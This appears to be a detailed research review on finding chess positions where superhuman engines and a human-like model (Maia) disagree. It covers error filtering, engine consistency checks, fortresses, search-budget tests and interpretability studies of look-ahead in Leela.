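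| False alarms repeated by the second check | False alarms left | Share of the set that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 995 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,950 | 83% |
| 30% | 29,850 | 63% |
| 100% | 99,500 | 33% |

The share of correct positions in the set depends on the repeat rate, which nobody has published for disagreement positions, and on how common real cases are, which nobody knows. With 5,000 real cases instead of 50,000, only 5% of the set would be correct after the first pass, and even an independent second check would raise that only to 83%. A researcher can estimate the quality of a finished set by analyzing a few hundred randomly chosen positions for hours each.

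The second check should differ from the first as much as possible. Stockfish and Leela pair well because, as Carlson points out, they explore moves and value positions differently. A deeper search is also worth the extra computing. Searching each of the 149,500 positions that passed the first check for a full minute takes about as much computing as the first pass. For endings with seven pieces or fewer, a lookup in complete tables of results replaces the search.

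Carlson searched a sample of 181,000 positions again, to a depth of 21 with a limit of thirty seconds, and reports that depth made little difference. This supports Matilda's use of the evaluations to predict what people play across many ordinary positions, but it is much weaker support for a disagreement set, which deliberately collects exceptional ones. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), a study that trained networks to compose new puzzles, describes an exceptional position in which White gives up both rooks and wins with only a queen and a bishop left to attack. The study reports that even Stockfish needs a moment to find the winning move, and then confirms that no other move wins.

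The final record should contain only the stake from the second search, not an average of the two. Stakes from the first search will be too high on average, because positions are more likely to pass the first test when that search overrates the engine's move.

The human-like model can be wrong too, and the moves that the players made provide a way to check it. Suppose a finished set has 50,000 positions, and the model gives the engine's move an average probability of 1% at the players' own ratings. Then about 500 of the players should have played that move. If 5,000 did, the model badly underestimates how often people find the engine's move in these positions. This check works only if the positions were selected without regard to the players' moves, so a researcher should not first discard every position in which the player found the engine's move.

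### How published studies have chosen positions

Nobody appears to have combined all these steps, but several selection rules resemble individual steps. In *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), Maia 1900 and Leela, both choosing moves without search, play as a team against Stockfish. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2026) scores suggested moves with both Stockfish and Maia.

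| Work | What it compares | Positions it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | Two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart | Those where the two policies disagree |
| *Modeling the Centaur* | Maia 1900 and Leela, both without search | Those that arise in the team's games against Stockfish |
| Carlson | Maia-3 and Stockfish | In one analysis, those where Maia-3's favourite is at least a pawn worse than the best candidate |
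| brendanlong | The player's real move and Stockfish's | Mainly those where the two differ, the choice matters and the game is still open |
| *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* | How a move looks to people and how strong it is | Those with a single winning move that seems wrong |
| Krishnan and Martens | Tactical rules, scored with Stockfish and Maia | 325,830 positions, with no selection for disagreement |

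Carlson's rule comes closest to a stake threshold with a human-like model, but it has no surprise threshold, and it compares Maia-3's top move only with other moves on Maia-3's list. brendanlong's rule uses what one person did, so it cannot distinguish a common mistake from a rare one. The single-solution rule for puzzles removes positions with several equally good moves. It also removes quiet positions in which two or three moves carry out the same plan, and a researcher looking for strategic ideas would want to keep those positions.

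### Tactics scored with both Stockfish and Maia

The study by Krishnan and Martens uses older tools, Stockfish 14 and the original Maia, because it was done years before its October 2026 preprint. An online bibliography of research that uses Lichess, *publications*, lists it among the papers of a March 2022 workshop at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

Krishnan and Martens wanted to produce rules of play that people can read. In their system, a tactic is a logical rule that recognises a pattern and suggests a move. For example, can_fork applies when a move would attack two enemy pieces at once. They adapted the patterns from PAL, an earlier program that learns logical rules from examples. They tested the tactics on 325,830 positions from 5,000 Lichess games, using Stockfish 14 and Maia 1100 to evaluate them, with both engines limited to looking one move ahead.

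They measured coverage, the share of positions in which a tactic applies, and divergence, the distance between the tactic's suggestions and a reference move. A follow-up, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026), defines divergence as the average, over the positions where the tactic applies, of

Σ σ(m) · d(m, a)

Here σ(m) is the probability that the tactic suggests move m, a is the move recorded in the data, and d is the distance between the two moves according to the chosen judge. The expected loss defined above is this divergence in one position, with the human-like model in place of the tactic, the engine's best move in place of the recorded move, and the difference in win probability as the distance.

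Krishnan and Martens compared the tactics with a baseline that plays random moves, and found a set of tactics that suggested moves about as strong as a human beginner's. In the follow-up, Krishnan and colleagues learned new rules from 1,297 moves by beginners and tested them on 100 others, this time using Stockfish 14 and Maia 1600 to evaluate moves. By Stockfish's measure, the rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. A test on 100 positions is small, and random play is a very weak baseline.

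The one-move limit restricts what the original tactics can express. In one example White has no immediate fork, so can_fork does not apply. But if White first captures on b4 with a knight, Black's best reply is to take on c7 with a rook, and White can then fork king and rook with a knight check on d5. A club player would call the whole sequence a tactic. Krishnan and Martens also left experiments with players for later, so the claim that people can understand the rules is untested.

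The larger problem for finding machine-only knowledge is that the study's Stockfish looks only one move ahead. It plays far below its full strength that way, so a difference between its scores and Maia's would be weak evidence of what a superhuman engine knows. The study also never singles out the positions where Stockfish and Maia choose different moves. Its readable rules might still help describe a set of such positions. A rule that applied often in those positions, and rarely in similar positions where the engine and the human-like model agree, would describe one kind of move that people miss. This would work only for patterns simple enough to write as a rule.

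## When the two models disagree, who is right?

A disagreement set is useful only if the engine's moves in it are better than the human ones. The stronger player is more likely to be right across all positions, but that may not hold in a disagreement set, because the set is not a random sample and engines also make mistakes. Whether a move is better also depends on who plays it, since a move that wins for an engine may lose for a person who has to find the next ten moves alone.

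### Maia and Leela as a team

Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted people, programs, and teams that paired a person with a program. These teams, known as centaurs, consistently took first place, although programs already played better than any human. Centaur players reported that it helped to know what they did better than their program and what it did better.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein simulated such a team with Maia 1900 and a Leela network, both playing without search. When Maia and Leela chose the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, starting from each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. Its score was the number of wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games.

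In the main experiment, Maia's partner was a weak Leela network of about the same strength, and the opponent was Stockfish 11 at a search depth of 1.

| Who chooses the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Team with expert manager, depth 1 | 0.4775 |
| Team with expert manager, best result at any depth | 0.501 |
| Team with trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Team with approximate oracle | 0.799 |

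A manager that picked at random scored somewhere between Leela and Maia, so mixing two styles does not help by itself.

The expert manager was Stockfish 14, which evaluated both moves and chose the one it rated higher. With this manager, the team scored well above Maia alone. Raising Stockfish's search depth from 1 to 15 made it much stronger but added little to the team's score. At depth 15, Stockfish would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves. Some of the gap between that and the team's 0.501 must come from positions where Maia's and Leela's moves were both poor.

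The trained manager was given the position but neither of the two moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took disagreements from practice games, played the game to the end from each move, and used the results to teach the manager which teammate's move to choose. The manager from the previous round made the decisions in these continuations. After several rounds, the manager did better than the expert, even though it could not compare the moves.

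When the teammates disagreed, the approximate oracle simulated the rest of the game after each proposed move, using the better teammate and an exact copy of the opponent, and chose the move with the better result. No manager could do this in a real game. Shoresh and Loewenstein take the oracle's score of 0.799 as evidence that the teammates complement each other far more than the other managers could exploit.

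That conclusion is probably too strong. Suppose two moves are equally good and each wins 40% of the time, with no draws. A manager that knows both results in advance wins if either move does. If the results are independent, that happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. The manager can also choose again at the next disagreement. So part of the oracle's score comes from knowing how the opponent will reply, and it would get that part even if Maia had nothing special to contribute. A team of two different Leela networks of equal strength would show how large this part is, but the study does not include one.

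Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger networks in three steps. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. At the first step both managers still improved on Leela alone, although the expert now did better than the trained manager. At the next two steps neither manager improved on Leela. The oracle still improved on it, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that the weaker player is right in a few important positions, which are hard to find because they are rare.

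When the players are about equally strong, looking at the position helps in deciding which one to trust, but when Leela is much stronger, nobody has found a better rule than always trusting Leela. A disagreement set compares Maia with a full-strength engine that also searches, so the difference in strength is larger than in any of these teams, and Maia should be right even less often.

### The better move depends on who plays on

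An engine's evaluation of a move assumes that strong play will follow. The expert manager picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest

Q_expert(s, a),

the expected result if the expert plays the rest of the game. The team needs the move with the highest

Q_team(s, a),

the expected result if Maia, Leela and their manager play the rest. The two can point to different moves. In an invented position, a sacrifice is worth 0.80 to a player who finds five exact moves afterwards and 0.35 to the team, which will miss one of them. A quiet move is worth 0.65 to the expert and 0.55 to the team. The expert chooses the sacrifice, and the team does worse. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is why a stronger expert barely helped, and they compare it to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overestimate what others can do.

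Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested the effect more directly. Each team had a strong player and a weak one, Maia 1100, and a coin flip before every move decided which of the two played it. One team's strong player was Leela. The other team's was an agent that looked two single moves ahead, considered who might play them, and picked the move with the best expected result.

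This agent scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but with Maia as a partner it scored 66.5% against Leela and Leela's Maia. Its own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of win probability compared with Leela's 1.16. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Hamade and colleagues found that the agent made the game easier for its own partner and set traps for the opposing Maia. Weakness alone does not explain this advantage, because a team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team.

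They also tested a variant called hand and brain, in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one decides where to move it. The best agent in this variant, Maia 1100 with a search added, scored 60% against Leela's team but under 1% against Leela in ordinary chess. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays this variant with a weaker partner, he often picks a move that he knows is not the best but that suits the partner.

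The stake defined for disagreement sets uses the engine's win probabilities, so it measures what a move is worth to someone who will keep playing like the engine. This makes it the right measure for finding what the engine knows, but a poor guide to what a club player should do. A coach would do better to play out both moves many times, with a human-like model playing both sides, and see which move scores more.

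The same play-outs would also help researchers. If the engine's move is better only when an engine continues, people would have to find several difficult moves, and learning only the first would not help. If the move is better even when Maia continues, its advantage remains under ordinary human play, which makes the position more promising for teaching. Nobody appears to have sorted a set of disagreements this way.

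### Can familiar chess ideas explain whom to trust?

In 1982 Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published a set of test positions for both people and chess programs. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary of the results, programs did better at tactics and people did better at positional problems, especially those about pawn structure.

Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether such ideas still work for Maia and Leela. They collected positions where the trained manager preferred Maia and positions where it preferred Leela, then compared the two groups on 15 measurements that a chess player would understand. Their effect size runs from 0.5, meaning no difference between the groups, to 1. These are the four largest effects and, for comparison, one measure of pawn structure, the number of separate groups of pawns:

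| Average in the position | Manager preferred Maia | Manager preferred Leela | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's attacking moves | 18.5 | 22.5 | 0.61 |
| Opponent's legal moves | 26.7 | 32.5 | 0.60 |
| Opponent's material, in points | 22.7 | 27.7 | 0.59 |
| Opponent's pawn groups | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| Team's own pawn groups | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.51 |

The effects are all small, but they follow a pattern. The team's own material averaged about the same whether the manager preferred Maia (28.2 points) or Leela (28.7), but its lead over the opponent differed. The team was 5.5 points ahead in the Maia positions, slightly more than a rook, and one point ahead in the Leela positions. Perhaps this weak Leela network was bad at finishing off won games, although the study does not test that.

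Combining the measurements worked better. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained a deep network to copy the trained manager's choices using only these measurements. As a manager, it scored 0.47, recovering about half of the trained manager's gain over Maia alone. A linear model, which adds up weighted measurements, chose the same player every time. They conclude that only a complex nonlinear combination works. The comparison is not quite fair, because the deep network learned by copying the trained manager, while the linear model learned from game results. A linear model that also copied the manager might have done better.

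The trained manager's attention weights show how strongly the network draws on each square. The weights were higher for pieces than for empty squares, and higher for attacked pieces than for other pieces, so the manager had learned some chess. They were no higher for the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves, which suggests that the manager judged the type of position and did not predict the two moves. This evidence is weak because the weights were averaged over all layers and attention heads, which could hide a few that do predict the moves.

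These tests describe the manager, which is a separate network. Nobody examined Leela's activations, so the tests are not evidence of what Leela represents internally. The manager may favor Leela in a certain kind of position because Leela encodes useful knowledge about it, because Maia blunders there, or because Stockfish at depth 1 defends such positions badly. The Leela network in this analysis was also no stronger than Maia, so we can learn little from it about superhuman play.

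### Human habits in Maia's moves

Shoresh and Loewenstein also let a Maia–Leela team play with a random manager and collected 10,000 pairs of moves from positions where Maia and Leela disagreed. They compared the moves in these pairs, looking for biases that Yochanan Afek and Emmanuel Neiman describe in *Invisible Chess Moves*, a 2012 book about good moves that people overlook.

Maia showed most of the expected human biases. It captured and gave check more often than Leela, which fits a human preference for forcing moves. It also castled more often and moved its knights, bishops and queen more, as beginners learn to do. Leela played more flank moves, which start and end within the three files at one edge of the board. But Maia moved backwards at least as often as Leela, although people are thought to overlook retreats.

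If Maia does not avoid retreats in general, as that last result suggests, then "people miss backward moves" is too simple an explanation for why they miss a move like AlphaZero's Qc1. The result also shows the need to control for the two players' different habits, which by themselves will put many quiet engine moves and many human captures in a disagreement set. To find out what is special about the positions where the engine is right, a researcher should compare them with other disagreements, where the same habits are present but the choice of move matters little.

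The habits also affect how people judge moves afterwards. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 8,574 annotated games from Lichess, in which users had marked 820 moves as brilliant with two exclamation points. They analysed each move with Leela and Maia 1900, adding searches of 10 to 100,000 positions to both models, and trained a network to predict which moves users would call brilliant. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

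They then set one input, Maia's estimate of the position after the move, to its lowest possible value and left Leela's estimate unchanged. The predicted brilliance rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a move's predicted brilliance tends to be higher when a strong engine rates it highly and a human-like model does not, which is close to the definition of a disagreement position. The effect is small and varied a lot between moves, with a standard deviation of 0.047, almost twice the average. Setting the estimate to an extreme value may also create combinations of inputs that never occur in real games.

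The study measures admiration, and people can admire a wrong move. It implies that players who look through a disagreement set will tend to admire the engine's moves because they are unexpected, so their approval is poor evidence that the moves are correct.

### Inconsistent evaluations

Nobody can look up the true value of most chess positions, but it is sometimes possible to show that an engine must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value, and tested whether engines evaluate them equally. They used four checks:

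- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Swapping the colours and mirroring the board should not change it either.
- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.
- The evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move.

If the two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, although the check cannot show which.

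Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with 400 positions per search, enough for superhuman play. In the colour check on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, the expected score changed by more than 0.125 in only 0.01% of them. After the recommended move, it changed by that much in 0.2% of positions. (They measure evaluations from −1 to 1, so these differences are half as large as the ones they report.) In one master game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move its estimate fell to 0%, because the move lets White force checkmate.

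A rate of 0.2% amounts to 20,000 positions in a search of ten million, although many of these would fail the surprise threshold and never enter a disagreement set.

The same failures occurred in 11.2% of positions when Leela evaluated each one without searching, and in 0.03% when it searched 3,200 positions. A single pass through the network is therefore much less reliable than the full engine, which is a reason to be cautious about any test that switches the search off.

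Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered and recombined positions, keeping those that Leela evaluated most inconsistently. Even when Leela examined 1,600 positions per search, the program found up to nine times as many of the severe failures as random sampling did. Building a disagreement set also selects for strange engine moves, so it too raises the share of engine failures.

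Stockfish failed the same checks more often than Leela, but its evaluations reach 0% and 100% more easily, which makes the differences between them look larger. Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation was more consistent than its neural network when it searched about fifty times as many positions to reach equal strength. With the same amount of search, it was generally no more consistent than the neural network and sometimes much less so. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that consistency depends more on the amount of search than on the quality of the evaluation.

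Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) are less worried about such failures in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. They repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish. That study used artificial positions as well as real ones and searched only ten single moves deep. They got the same results under the same conditions, but Stockfish was much more consistent with positions from real games and deeper searches. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

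Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves. This order changes when the board is mirrored, and it can affect the result when search depth is limited. They call this a feature of how modern engines search, not a bug.

The label makes no difference to someone building a disagreement set, since a wrong stake is wrong whatever caused it. The depth required can also be considerable. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 at depth 20 gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but in the mirrored position it gave the same side 2.17. On the Elo curve these are expected scores of about 0.59 and 0.78. The 0.18 difference is well above a stake threshold of 0.10. So it makes sense to evaluate every surviving position both as it stands and with colours swapped, and to discard it if the stake does not hold up in both.

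### Fortresses and other lasting errors

An engine can also be consistently wrong. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the opponent cannot break through, however much extra material the opponent has. A person can often see this, but a program that searches move by move may keep evaluating the position as winning for the stronger side because it still has its extra material.

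*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela built a fortress in a losing position and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions at one point and still rated its advantage at +7. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than a hundred moves. The paper equates +3 with a winning chance of over 99%, but the Elo curve would give about 85%, so the size of the disagreement also depends on how a researcher converts pawns into probabilities. The paper's own network, without any search, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%.

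In another game, Leela pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. Leela won, but Stockfish did not rate its own position as worse until several moves later, after searching hundreds of millions of positions. To test whether their network favored the move because of the trap, Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, which makes the trap impossible. The probability of the pawn push fell from 37% to 4.8%. This is a good way to check what the network's choice of move depends on, and it needs no access to the network's internals.

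Monroe and Chalmers trained the Leela networks that played these games, and they selected the examples. So the games show that such errors happen, but not how often. Fortresses are especially likely to mislead in a disagreement set because they produce a large stake that survives deeper searching. Suppose Stockfish's move wins a pawn but blocks the position, while Maia's move keeps it open. Stockfish's choice would look like superhuman insight, but Maia's move may be the only one that keeps winning chances.

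Go offers a more extreme case. In a 2023 study that Shoresh and Loewenstein describe, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat a superhuman Go program. The network beat the program, which beats people, yet people could easily beat the network. A program's results against people therefore cannot guarantee that it will correctly evaluate a position chosen because it is unusual. The study does not show that chess engines have equally serious weaknesses.

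### Ways to settle a disputed position

For endings with few pieces, endgame tablebases give an exact answer. They store the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They are free to use on Lichess, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* when Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the seven-piece set. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases with engines, which can play any position but usually cannot guarantee that a move is good.

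Tablebases also let us measure how often engines make mistakes. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on about 20.6 million four-piece positions, counting a mistake whenever it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, a strong Leela network made mistakes in 47,581 positions, or 0.23%. With 400 simulated continuations per move, it made 714 mistakes, about one in every 29,000 positions.

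Some of the remaining errors would surprise people. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) studied positions where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn. Stockfish without search rarely threw away the win, but in 87% of the cases where it did, the pawn was under attack, and human players usually just take the pawn in that situation.

Most disagreements come from middlegames, which have far more than the seven pieces that tablebases cover, so error rates from simple endings may not carry over to them. Tablebases also don't show how hard a draw is for a person to hold, though they can show how many moves a win takes.

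For other positions, a researcher can play out both moves many times between strong engines, with enough randomness that the games differ. This takes a lot of games. Without draws and with even chances, the standard error of the difference between two moves after n games each is about

√(0.5 / n).

Each move needs 200 games for a true difference of 0.10 to be twice the standard error, and 5,000 games for a difference of 0.02. Draws reduce these numbers, but small differences still take many games to detect.

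In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) found that a few hundred games can mislead about which opening move is best. They compared ten first moves, with 290 games for each move at each of three strength settings of a weakened Stockfish. The leading move changed from one setting to the next, but they found no reliable evidence that the setting affected which moves were better. In simulations where the moves' true win rates typically differed by three percentage points, the top-scoring move was truly the best only about 44% of the time.

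Play-outs are also limited by the weaknesses of whoever plays them. If a move is good because of a plan that neither engine finds, the games will not show the move's value. Play-outs are better at exposing fortresses, since the side with the supposed advantage has to make progress eventually. The game that Monroe and Chalmers describe was in effect such a play-out, and the draw corrected an evaluation that was still wrong after a search of 11 billion positions.

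The remaining option is to consult a second engine that works differently. Leela's network recognised the fortress that Stockfish misjudged, and Stockfish solved Plaskett's puzzle when Leela could not. Maharaj and colleagues report that Leela still put the chances after the winning move at only 4.9% at the end of its search. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes other forced wins that Leela's kind of search can miss because the policy directs too little of the search to the key move. Stockfish's kind of search would typically find such a checkmate almost at once.

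Two engines may still misjudge the same fortress, and even a single engine's preferred move may change as it searches longer. In an endgame that Haque and colleagues studied, Leela's policy preferred the winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations switched to a king move that only draws. Searches of 2,700 or more simulations switched back to the pawn move. Anyone who stopped at 1,600 would have concluded that the search had corrected a mistake in the policy. It is therefore worth recording the preferred move at several search lengths and treating a late change as a sign that the position is not settled.

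If Stockfish and Leela still disagree after a long search, they can play the position against each other, with each engine taking the side it rates more highly than the other does. One of them will usually have to change its evaluation as the game goes on. Positions that are still unclear should stay out of the set, which makes little difference when there are thousands of others.

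## Is the engine's advantage knowledge or calculation?

Even when the engine's move is clearly better than Maia's, the engine may have found it only by calculating further than people can. A full-strength engine learned chess from different material than Maia did, but it also examines millions of positions before it moves, while Maia looks only at the current one.

Comparing Maia with Leela's policy, with search switched off in both, removes the difference in calculation. If Leela's policy already ranks the engine's move first, the engine did not need to examine millions of positions to find it, and its advantage probably comes from what the network learned. If only a long search finds the move, calculation is the more likely explanation.

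### The search-budget test

A researcher can go further and plot the engine's preference against the amount of search. The first point on the plot is the policy's probability for the move. After that, the engine searches the position with 100 simulated continuations, then 10,000, then a million, and the researcher notes what share of them began with the move. Four invented positions show what the plot can look like:

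| Share going to the engine's move | One pass | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at once | 58% | 66% | 81% | 93% |
| Near miss | 28% | 47% | 78% | 91% |
| Found late | 1% | 1% | 4% | 88% |
| Found, lost and found again | 55% | 21% | 12% | 84% |

Even when a strong network without search misses the solution to a puzzle, it often seems to rank that move highly. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested a strong Leela network without search on 100,000 puzzles. The network solved 93.9% of them, and in 71% of its failures the solution was its second choice. Looking only at the policy's top move would attribute all of the missed solutions to calculation, including those the network ranked second without search. It is better to record the probability and rank of the solution.

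The last row of the table makes it hard to reduce the plot to one number. In an endgame from Haque and colleagues' study, for example, Leela's search dropped the policy's winning move and later returned to it. This position needs no search if the number is the budget at which the move first comes out on top, but up to 2,700 simulations if it is the budget from which the move stays there. The second definition is safer, and a researcher should keep the whole plot as well.

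A late rise in the evaluation can also have two causes. The move may be hard to verify, or the policy may have given it so little probability that the search was slow to try it, as happened to Leela in Plaskett's puzzle. Playing the engine's move on the board and searching from there shows which cause applies. If the evaluation rises almost immediately, the hard part was considering the move, and a person could perhaps learn to consider such moves. If the rise still takes millions of positions, as it did in that puzzle, telling a person to consider the move would not help them much.

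Nobody appears to have run this test on a set of disagreements between an engine and a human-like model.

### Puzzles that only a deep search solves

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* turned a similar idea into a score. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted networks to compose puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions, so they needed an automatic measure of counter-intuitiveness. They used a shallow Stockfish search to approximate intuition and a deep one to approximate the truth, and tried three main ways of comparing them:

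- the difference between the shallow and the deep evaluation of the winning move
- the total error in the evaluation as the search goes on, which is large when the engine stays wrong for a long time
- the critical point, which is the depth, time or number of positions at which Stockfish first chooses the final solution

They tuned the score on 84 hand-picked positions and tested it on 41 others, of which 21 were counter-intuitive. The test measured average precision, which is 1 if the score ranks every counter-intuitive position above all the rest. Critical depth alone reached 0.74, and so did the final score, which combines it with a small penalty for winning moves that capture something. The simple difference between shallow and deep evaluations reached only 0.32, which is suspiciously bad because a random order would score a little over 0.5. The test set of 41 positions is too small to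 settle how much better critical depth is.

The researchers also used AlphaZero to measure how much the probability of the best move rises between the policy and the end of the search. This is close to running the search-budget test at only its two end points. Adding AlphaZero's measures to the score did not improve the test result, so the researchers left them out.

A position counted as a creative puzzle if it passed a threshold on this score and had a single solution, meaning the best move's winning chances were at least 0.5 above the second-best move's. Only 0.03% of positions from ordinary Lichess games qualified, compared with 2.1% of Lichess puzzles. A network trained on those puzzles produced qualifying positions 0.22% of the time, and further training that rewarded such positions raised this to 2.5%.

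Eight players rated 2000 to 2400 on Lichess then judged ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. All forty puzzles had passed the automatic test.

| Source | Counter-intuitive | Creative | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet of selected generated puzzles | 2.12 | 2.48 | 2.59 |
| Chess books | 2.05 | 2.39 | 2.74 |
| Generated, selected automatically | 1.98 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Lichess puzzles | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

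The generated puzzles came close to those from books, but each source had only ten puzzles, so the small differences at the top mean little. People also helped choose the booklet's puzzles by reviewing the fifty highest-scoring ones for each theme.

In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) collected reviews of the booklet from Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. The reviewers found some positions trivial and others unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. They rarely agreed on the best puzzles, but all three admired the one in which White gives up both rooks. White starts with Rg6+, leaving both rooks open to capture. After Black takes one, White quietly moves the queen from a7 to a1. Black takes the other rook, and White's queen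 enters on f6 with a decisive attack. Levitt remarked that the solver has to calculate the sacrifice accurately and also see the long queen move, which is harder to spot because it is so untypical. The puzzle therefore needs both calculation and an unusual idea.

A high critical depth means that Stockfish itself had to calculate before it found the move, so counter-intuitiveness in this sense is not evidence of knowledge that only the engine has. Someone looking for such knowledge should be more interested in moves that the engine finds at once and people still miss.

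How deeply an engine must search is also an imperfect measure of how hard a position is for people. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score's correlation with the puzzle's difficulty rating was only 0.34. During training, the network learned to make positions artificially hard for engines, for instance by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks. A person may see that the checks achieve nothing. The study suggests improving the measure by replacing the shallow search with Maia, a model of the moves people play.

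### How good is a single pass?

The search-budget test assumes that a network without search has judgement worth studying. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a Lichess account using only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid, which they place clearly below the best human players. Monroe and Chalmers report that their network needs a thirtieth of the computation to match earlier networks that play at grandmaster level without search.

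Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because a network's rating depends heavily on its opponents. The network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), for example, is rated 2895 against people in Lichess blitz but 2299 in a tournament of engines. Nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where people have time to calculate.

Networks called "searchless" also choose moves in different ways. Leela's policy picks a move in one forward pass, while the *Amortized Planning* network evaluates the position after every legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead. Both learned from search, and the *Amortized Planning* network learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

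A network without search is not known to be superhuman overall, although it may judge some positions better than any person does. If it ranks a move first without searching, that shows the move came from knowledge rather than calculation, but only a deep search can show that the move is good.

### Does the network look ahead within one pass?

Even a move that the policy finds at once might involve calculation, if the network works through future moves inside a single pass. Jenner and colleagues tested this on a 15-layer Leela network, which keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could study what it stores about a particular square.

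The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much smaller network to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

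For each puzzle, they made an altered version by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one piece. The change had to cut Leela's probability for the solution to below 10% while hardly affecting the small network. This selects changes that matter for a reason the small network does not detect.

They then used activation patching, running the original puzzle through Leela but replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered twin. If the probability of the solution falls, that square held information the network needed. In the example, the important square in the early layers is h6, where the two positions differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give checkmate two half-moves later, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to move.

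The same pattern held on average. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the solver's second move lands would lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. Replacing those of the most important other square would lower it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a part of layer 12 that often passes information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this single connection was enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less.

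Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the landing square of the solver's second move, given the landing square of the first. It was correct in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The paper's summary describes this as predicting the move, but the probe predicted only the landing square. The task was also easier than it would be in ordinary positions, because every puzzle had a forced line that Leela had already solved.

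### The case for pattern recognition

These results could also come from a network that recognises patterns. A player who knows a standard checkmate sees the arrangement of pieces and knows where the queen and knight will go, without working it out each time. A network that stored many such patterns would also hold information about later squares, and removing that information would also make it less likely to find the first move. Jenner and colleagues take this possibility seriously, citing evidence that networks with Leela's general structure tend to add up the results of many simple, shallow computations.

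The researchers answer that they chose the puzzles and the altered twins to defeat simple patterns, since the small network fails on the puzzles and overlooks the change in the twins. They also tested parts of Leela that follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight or a rook. Blocking the output of these parts from the square of the second move should stop the network from working out what the piece would do there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the effect was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Blocking the parts for other types of piece had little effect.

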